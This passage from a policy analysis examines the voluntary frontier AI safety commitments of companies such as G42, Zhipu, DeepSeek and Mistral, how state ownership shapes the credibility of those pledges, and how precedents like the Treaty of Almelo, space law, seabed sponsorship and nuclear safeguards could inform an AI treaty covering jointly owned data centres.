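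Nobody can enforce these commitments. The British and South Korean governments announced the signatures but gave themselves no power to punish a breach. The text also lets signatories change their approach if they publicly explain why, so it is hard to say when weakening a framework becomes a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

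Under the Seoul text, developers should consult their "home government", the government of the country where they are headquartered, about their thresholds where appropriate. They should also share details with it that are too sensitive to publish. This makes sense when the government is separate from the company, but for G42 it could mean consulting its own chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered a serious limitation. Seventeen Chinese companies made separate commitments in December 2024 through an industry alliance. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the alliance as part of CAICT, a state-linked research institute, and finds its commitments very similar to Seoul's. Both cover testing, security and transparency in similar ways, but the translation in AGORA's *Artificial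 Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) contains no promise to withhold a dangerous model. Signatories should define "realistic" risk baselines, but the text leaves open what they must do if a model crosses one. It sets no penalties, although a state-linked institute may be able to apply informal pressure.

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signatories still have to obey the Act, as Kroet (2025) points out, and so do developers that refuse to sign. The main benefit of signing is an easier relationship with the regulator. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The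 code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Their developers are expected to assign responsibility for serious risks at every level of the company and must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

The G7's reporting framework is a questionnaire about how a developer manages risk. The OECD publishes the answers, and the only penalty for a poor answer is embarrassment. The Future of Life Institute lists substantive answers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none from Mistral, even though it is based in France, a G7 member. The Chinese companies Zhipu and DeepSeek have not answered either, but China is not in the G7.

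Companies made two more pledges at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, both of which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes as voluntary. They pledged to gather evidence about how people really use AI, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, and to evaluate models in more languages and local contexts. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* lists the Indian developer Sarvam among the participants. A company could keep both pledges while releasing a model that helps people make weapons. This is consistent with Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which describes a shift at the summit from safety towards adoption and development.

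### Who signed, and who published a framework

The UK government added more signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page in February 2025, and the list now includes two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, tracks which signatories have published a framework.

| Entity | Seoul | Chinese commitments | EU Code | Published safety framework |
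|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | No | No | Yes, February 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | Yes | No | No | None by December 2025 |
| Humain | No | No | No | None known |
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | No | None by June 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | None by June 2026 |
| Moonshot | No | Not in the first group | No | None known |
| Mistral | Yes | No | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
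| China Mobile | No | Yes | No | None known |
| China Telecom | No | Through a subsidiary | No | None known |

Humain and Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, are on none of the three lists.

Which company in a group signs can affect what a commitment covers. A Beijing company, which AGORA's translation calls "DeepQuest", signed the Chinese commitments for DeepSeek, but the state funds bought shares in a Hangzhou company. Chinese officials would probably ignore this distinction, but DeepSeek could use it as an excuse for not complying. China Mobile signed as a group, whereas China Telecom signed through its AI subsidiary, so its promise may not cover data centres that other parts of the group run.

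### Operators and shareholders promised almost nothing

China Mobile's signature is unusually relevant to data centres because the Chinese commitments ask companies to monitor and protect the hardware that AI systems run on, test it for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents. These duties probably cover China Mobile's data centre in Hohhot. They would help keep intruders away from a tenant's model, but China Mobile did not promise to check whether the model itself was dangerous.

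The Seoul commitments cover only a signatory's own models. Mistral has signed them, as has Nvidia (MLex, 2025), and both are shareholders in Campus IA at Fouju, but their signatures do not oblige Campus IA to ask what a tenant is training. Naver and Samsung Electronics also signed. Both are connected to the consortium behind South Korea's national computing centre, Naver through its cloud subsidiary, but the joint company that will run the centre did not sign.

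Among the Stargate UAE partners, G42 and OpenAI have signed the Seoul commitments but Oracle has not. OpenAI's commitments would apply to an OpenAI model there. If Oracle rented machines to a developer that had not signed, the commitments would not cover that developer's model, even though a signatory had built the data centre.

The state investors Mubadala, MGX, Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and Bpifrance are not on any of the lists either, so any of them could press a company to release a model early without itself breaking a commitment.

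### Who inside the company can halt a release?

G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, just before the summit in France. METR and SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, helped develop it. The framework initially covers two dangers, biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and may later add others, such as advanced manipulation. G42 tests models for related abilities throughout their development and then applies two four-level scales. One covers safeguards against misuse, from basic precautions to phased releases and hostile testing. The other covers security for the model weights, and only models at its lowest level are candidates for open release.

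A Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the process. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, names four people who lead it: the chief responsible AI officer, Andrew Jackson; the head of technology risk, Alexander Trafton; the head of responsible AI, Adele O'Herlihy; and the general counsel, Martin Edelman. All four work for G42, and Edelman is also a director of both G42 and MGX. If a model approaches a threshold, G42 can add safeguards, change the model's behaviour or limit its deployment. But G42's summary of the framework does not establish whether the board could overrule Peng Xiao, the chief executive.

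G42 also promised annual external reviews and transparency reports. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* has sections on risk assessments before development and deployment, and on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This is more than Zhipu, Mistral or TII has offered, although G42 decides how much of a reviewer's findings to publish.

Zhipu had not published a framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control but had not published it because the field was changing quickly. Zhipu also reported that it could return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It has an incident commander, a round-the-clock duty roster and an emergency line to government agencies. These preparations are useful for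 a chatbot, but not for a model whose weights Zhipu has published.

Neither Zhipu nor Mistral makes clear who could block a release, although Mistral may have given the EU's AI Office an unpublished framework. Judging by who holds power at DeepSeek and TII, Liang Wenfeng could probably block a release at DeepSeek, and the government council that owns TII could probably do so there.

### What independent assessments found

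*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, and a framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The frameworks were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would decide or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. However, SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, had helped G42 write one of the twelve.

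The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer 2026 grades, seven experts examined evidence up to 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert gave letter grades in the areas they knew, and the institute averaged them on a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic came first with 2.66 (C+). Zhipu got 0.88 (D-), DeepSeek got 0.47 (F), and Mistral came last with 0.33 (F).

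A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Zhipu 0.62 and DeepSeek 0.37. The indicators have changed since, so the small increases are weak evidence of improvement. Low grades also partly reflect missing information, because the experts rely on what companies disclose, and neither DeepSeek nor Mistral answered the institute's survey. The index doesn't include any Gulf developer. Outsiders have assessed the text of G42's published framework, but there is no comparable public grade for how well the company follows it.

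Observers disagree about whether the Chinese signatories have kept their promises. A commenter on the AI Frontiers article objected that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the December commitments. These disclosures are better than nothing, but they are the companies' own accounts. One of the Future of Life Institute's experts gave little credit for signing commitments without a framework and called the commitments "generic".

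### What a promise is worth in each country

A promise is worth more if the company can keep it, the government can't secretly cancel it, and outsiders would notice a breach. The table applies these criteria to the main national arrangements. The entries are judgements based on ownership, law and past behaviour, since most of these promises have never been seriously tested.

| Arrangement | Could the entity carry out its government's promise? | Would its own promise survive a contrary state order? | Could outsiders detect a breach? |
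|---|---|---|---|
| China: Zhipu, DeepSeek | Yes, if officials check before release | Very unlikely | Often, but only after release |
| UAE: G42, TII | Yes, very quickly | Very unlikely | Rarely, without help from an insider |
| Saudi Arabia: Humain | Yes, very quickly | It has signed none of these commitments | Rarely |
| France: Mistral | Only if a law or contract requires it | Probably, because it could go to court | The EU's AI Office could |
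| Canada: Cohere | Only if a law or the payment terms require it | Probably, for the same reason | Partly, by comparing its conduct with its framework |
| United States: OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, when Washington uses its legal powers | Sometimes, at a high price | More often than elsewhere |
| South Korea: Naver | Yes, for models that the AI Basic Act covers | Probably | The ministry could; the public less easily |
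| India: Sarvam | Mainly for work on subsidised chips | Probably | There is little in its pledges to check |

Suppose Beijing promised other governments that no Chinese developer would release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 already lists this kind of misuse as a risk (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the framework is only guidance. Officials could almost certainly stop Zhipu from publishing a dangerous model if they knew about it. But they might not know, because the registration rules mainly concern content and may not cover weights published on a foreign website.

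Foreign governments could test Zhipu's models, but too late to keep a dangerous one from spreading. Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, completed its assessment on 8 July and judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. The testers could examine its abilities and safeguards without Zhipu's permission. But if they had found that it could give serious help with biological weapons, people would already have had 22 days to download it.

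The UAE has the opposite weakness. Suppose G42's governance board found that a new model could help attackers shut down a power grid, and restricted it to a small research team. Suppose Sheikh Tahnoon, as national security adviser, then ordered G42 to give the model to a security agency. The four officials on the board would not have the power to refuse. G42 could leave the episode out of its transparency report, since the Seoul text allows signatories to withhold information whose release would increase risk. Under the text, G42 would still be expected to share the details with its home government, which would have given the order.

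Employees are sometimes the only people who could reveal such a breach. California's law on advanced AI protects staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The Future of Life Institute found no comparable whistleblower framework in China. Of the nine companies it graded, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a full whistleblowing policy. Mistral says it has one but has not published it.

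### Do state ties make a promise more credible?

One view is that international safety commitments do reach these jointly owned entities, because a government can make a company keep its commitments. G42's quick break with its Chinese suppliers supports this view. G42 also published its safety framework on time, while Mistral, whose government hosted the summit that set the deadline, did not. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that China's binding rules gave Chinese companies stronger basic accountability on some measures than their foreign rivals had.

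These examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. The Chinese result comes from regulation, which applies to private developers too. G42 had an unusual reason to look responsible in February 2025, because it needed American chips and had promised Microsoft that it would follow rules on responsible AI. TII, which is wholly state-owned and had no such deal with Microsoft, missed the same deadline. Of the five signatories in the table of commitments, G42 and Cohere published frameworks, while TII, Zhipu and Mistral did not. State ownership does not explain that pattern, although five cases are too few to rule out an effect.

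The opposite view is that a company close to the state can't keep a promise the state wants it to break. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, in which foreign state funds hold minority stakes but the US government owns no shares. Earlier in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. A company chaired by the national security adviser could hardly have refused.

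Anthropic was independent enough of Washington to resist Pentagon pressure to weaken its promises, but it apparently gave way to commercial pressure on one of them. In February 2026 it replaced its commitment to pause on its own with one that depends partly on what competitors do. State owners could in principle accept the cost of a pause, but none of the state investors in Zhipu, G42 or Cohere has publicly offered to do so.

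Relying on the state also discourages a company from thinking for itself. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised Zhipu and DeepSeek for deferring entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks, and called this "complete passivity". Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, is a partial exception. He was the only leader of the nine companies to sign an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though his signature doesn't commit Zhipu to anything.

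State ties therefore make a promise more credible when the state wants the company to keep it, as it might with an export ban on a dangerous model. They make a promise less credible when the state would gain from a breach, as it might with a limit on military use. No refusal like Anthropic's is publicly known at G42, Zhipu or Humain. Their executives may have resisted an order in private, but a foreign government deciding whether to trust them would have no way to find out.

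## How could a treaty bind an entity that is part state and part private?

A treaty could give that foreign government a right to find out by requiring inspections and reports. But treaties bind states, not companies, so a treaty on AI would have to make some state responsible for each company. That is difficult when one state owns the company, another hosts it and a third supplies its chips. Governments have already faced similar problems with uranium, satellites and deep-sea mining.

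### Urenco: a veto without a share

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, using gas centrifuges that could also make material for bombs. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the rest equally. The German government has no stake of its own.

The three countries signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, a year before they set up the company. Urenco's board runs the business, while a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises anything that could spread nuclear weapons. Each government has one vote and every decision must be unanimous, so each has a veto. The treaty's text, in the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971), requires the committee's agreement for:

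- sending centrifuge designs, equipment or enriched uranium outside the three countries
- licensing the technology for use elsewhere
- changing who owns the joint company
- choosing sites for major plants

The committee also decides questions about secrecy and about safeguards, which are checks that nobody diverts uranium to weapons. It can issue directives that the company must carry out.

Germany therefore has a veto over exports without owning a share, and a private investor that bought a third of Urenco would not get a veto. When Britain planned to sell its stake in 2013, the UK government's *Government to proceed with Urenco sale to realise value for the taxpayer* confirmed that the committee's supervision would continue. European and international inspectors also check the uranium at each plant under the safeguards rules that apply in the plant's host country, regardless of who owns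 the shares.

Other clauses make the treaty hard to evade. The governments may not use centrifuges commercially outside the joint arrangement, so none of them could move the work to a sister company. A government that wants to leave must give a year's notice, and its duties on safeguards and secrecy continue until the parties agree on replacements. When Urenco built a plant in the United States and later shared its technology business with a French company, the American and French governments had to sign treaties accepting the same conditions.

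The German utilities and the Dutch government also considered selling in 2013. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) argued that a sale was unlikely to increase the risk of proliferation, because governments, not shareholders, protect the technology. The Dutch government was more cautious and wanted the treaty governments to have the power to approve buyers, dismiss directors and take away a shareholder's votes. Other shareholders' representatives and potential buyers warned that such terms would deter investors, much as South Korea's first terms for its computing centre did. Urenco has the same owners today, so the treaty has never been tested with outside owners.

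### How A. Q. Khan got the designs

The Joint Committee did not prevent Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, from committing one of the most damaging thefts in nuclear history. Khan joined FDO, a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, in May 1972. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week.

According to *Part 1* (2021) of a series on the affair that draws on British archives, Khan spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge and could take documents home. The committee had to approve any national of another country who worked on the project, but a Dutch security officer failed to tell it about Khan. He lost his access to centrifuge work in 1975 after security concerns arose, and returned to Pakistan. The stolen technology later turned up in secret nuclear programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran.

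The Dutch government's partners learned of the breach only years later. In Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, a member asked why the Dutch had waited four years to tell them. The prime minister replied that Britain had received the Dutch inquiry's report in confidence and that she could not discuss its findings. Britain might not have been able to take the matter to arbitration, because the treaty lets any of the three governments block arbitration on security grounds. According to Hansard (1979), the committee responded by having each country's security authorities report regularly on whether people were following the existing rules.

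The committee had a veto over foreign staff, but it could refuse only the people it heard about. Tracing Urenco's shareholders would not have caught Khan, since he worked for a subcontractor. Counting uranium would not have caught him either, because he took designs.

Model weights, like centrifuge designs, can be copied without removing the original. Chips are more like uranium, because inspectors can count them. An AI treaty would need rules for both, and the rules on weights would have to cover contractors and cloud administrators as well as the developer's own staff. The centrifuges in Urenco's plants are now "black boxes", so the companies that run them mostly cannot see the technology inside. AI chips have a rough equivalent in confidential computing, which is meant to let a machine run a model without exposing it to the machine's operator. But Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that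 skilled attackers could break the current versions (*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025).

### Satellites: the state answers for private companies

Under Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, a state is responsible for its "national activities" in space whether a government agency or a private company carries them out, so a company's mix of public and private shareholders makes no difference. The "appropriate" state must authorise a company's activities and keep supervising them. Article VI is much stricter than the general rules of attribution, which would first require proof that the state had directed the company.

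States enforce the rule through licensing. In January 2018 an American start-up, Swarm Technologies, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. Swarm later paid a penalty of $900,000. The regulator could punish the company even though the launch took place in India, because Swarm was American and needed American licences to do business.

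A separate 1972 convention on damage lets victims claim from any state that launched an object, paid for the launch or provided the territory. Each can be liable for the full amount. The states involved must also agree which of them will register the object, so that outsiders know whom to ask about it.

AI has no general equivalent of a launch licence, despite chip export controls and the EU's notification rule. A training run is also much harder to see than a rocket. The space treaty also fails to define "national activities". If an AI treaty did the same, and Abu Dhabi's MGX owned most of a data-centre company in France, lawyers could argue about whether the company's work was an Emirati activity, a French one or both.

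### Seabed mining: no sponsor, no contract

The law on deep-sea mining is clearer about companies with ties to two states. A company that wants to mine the international seabed, even a state-owned one, needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and it can get one only if a state sponsors it. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) set out the sponsoring state's obligations in *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

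The company needs sponsorship from its state of nationality. If another state or its nationals have "effective control" of the company, that state must sponsor it too. In practice this second requirement has been weak. For years Nauru was the only sponsor of Nauru Ocean Resources, although a Canadian business, The Metals Company, owned it.

A sponsor owes due diligence, so it must regulate and supervise the company but does not guarantee the company's conduct. The standard is higher for riskier activities, and a sponsor must not ignore plausible signs of danger just because the science is uncertain. A private contract with the company is not enough, partly because outsiders could not check its terms. By that standard, France could not meet its duties at Fouju through a confidential shareholders' agreement, and the United States could not rely on Microsoft's unpublished agreement with G42.

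If two sponsors both fail in their duties, each can be liable for all the damage that results. But if both have met their duties and the company cannot pay in full, nobody has to cover the rest. The chamber suggested that the Authority set up a trust fund for such cases. An AI treaty could set up a similar fund, paid for by a small levy on large data centres.

The chamber also refused to give developing countries a generally lower standard, because companies from rich countries might then register wherever the rules were weakest. Companies can still try to bypass the system, as The Metals Company did in 2025 when it applied to the United States, which has not joined the convention, for permission to mine. AI developers could avoid such a system more easily, since no international authority can refuse them a contract.

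### Nuclear safeguards: the host must account for everything

Most countries without nuclear weapons have a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It covers all nuclear material in peaceful use on the state's territory, or under its jurisdiction or control elsewhere. The state keeps accounts of the material, and the agency's inspectors check those accounts against what they find. The state must declare uranium owned by a private company in the same way as uranium it owns itself.

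The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also restricts exporters, who may supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if safeguards will apply to the material. Safeguards can cover a territory that is not a party to the treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under an arrangement that includes the United States. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, so an AI treaty would need a similar arrangement.

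Chips suit this approach in some ways, because few companies can make them and each is a physical object with a serial number. But nobody keeps national accounts of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to a particular site, though it was looking only for very large sites. Inspectors need to know the site. A cloud company's total does not show how many of its chips are in Malaysia and how many are in Texas, or which government should declare them.

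Counting chips also reveals less than measuring uranium. An inspector can test whether uranium is close to weapons grade, but the same chip can run a harmless chatbot or train a dangerous model, so AI inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing.

### What the AI proposals do about ownership

Recent proposals mostly follow the nuclear model and place duties on the state with jurisdiction. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many in little more than a day. Each state would have to stop "any entity within its jurisdiction" from exceeding the limit, and to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Data centres could remain privately owned.

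The draft defines 20 terms but not "jurisdiction". This matters for a sovereign fund that invests abroad, because its home government has jurisdiction over the fund while the host has jurisdiction over the data centre. The draft also allows only its parties to own or operate the chips it covers, but it does not specify whether a company in a member state could keep its chips if a fund from a non-member bought 30% of the company. The draft deals better with chips that cross a border, since the sending and receiving states must both coordinate the transfer with the treaty's technical body.

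Baker and colleagues ask how inspectors could tell whether a cloud provider or its customer was responsible for a violation, and whether a government was behind it. They suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations. If a host government reported a company, it was probably not involved, while silence would count against it. This is a sensible starting point, but silence may just mean that the provider could not tell what its customer was doing. In Abu Dhabi, a report from G42 and one from the government might also come from the same person.

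Other work leaves the question of ownership largely open. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a treaty body that could inspect sites in every signatory state. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight sets of proposals and find that seven include a register of chip locations, but only one restricts cloud access for countries outside the agreement. They assess technical feasibility and deliberately leave out legal and sovereignty problems, which are the main difficulty for a jointly owned data centre.

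### One data centre, three states

Suppose an Emirati state fund owns 70% of a Kenyan company, which runs a data centre in Kenya with American chips. A tenant trains a model there that exceeds an agreed limit. The table shows which governments would be accountable for the breach under each set of rules, if those rules applied to AI and all three countries had agreed to them.

| Rules | UAE (money) | Kenya (land) | United States (chips) |
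|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Almelo | Yes, as a party | Yes, as a party | Yes, as a party |
| Outer Space Treaty, Article VI | Unclear | Yes | No |
| Seabed sponsorship | Yes, if it has effective control | Yes | No |
| Nuclear safeguards | Probably not | Yes | Only for its exports |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unclear | Yes | Only for the shipment |

Kenya would have to answer under all five. This is practical, because Kenyan officials can enter the building and order the operator to stop the machines. But Kenya might also be the weakest of the three, because its regulator would have to confront the fund that paid for the site and might have no specialists who could judge what the tenant was training.

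Under the seabed rules, the UAE and Kenya could both be held responsible. Anyone the model harmed could then claim the full damages from the richer state, but each government might leave the inspections to the other. Under the space treaties, the states agree which of them will keep the register. Doing the same here would reduce that risk without releasing the other state from liability.

In several situations, there might be no state to hold responsible. Kenya might not have signed the treaty. Both governments might have met their obligations under the seabed rules, leaving the victims with a claim against a company that could not pay. Or the tenant might be a Brazilian start-up that downloaded the finished weights to São Paulo. Kenya would be responsible for the training run, but no state would be responsible for what happened to the copy unless Brazil had also signed. A rule like Almelo's,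 which requires consent before designs leave the treaty countries, would make the download a violation, but someone would still have to detect it.

The best combination would probably make the host state responsible for the chips and the developer's home state responsible for the weights. The owner's state would promise not to use its votes or orders to obstruct an inspection, and would share liability if it broke that promise. Exporters would ship chips only to hosts that had accepted inspections. Each duty would then fall on a government with the power to carry it out, and selling shares would not change who was responsible.

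Governments would find it much harder to agree on this treaty than Urenco's founders did on theirs, because those founders were three friendly neighbours that all wanted the same plants. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and their draft would let the United States and China veto its technical body's decisions. The exporter's duty could come first, because Washington already decides who may receive advanced chips and could require hosts to consent to inspections in return. For chips already in place, it could act through the operator instead, as Richardson and colleagues suggest. If an American company ran the Kenyan site, Washington could order it to report large training runs.
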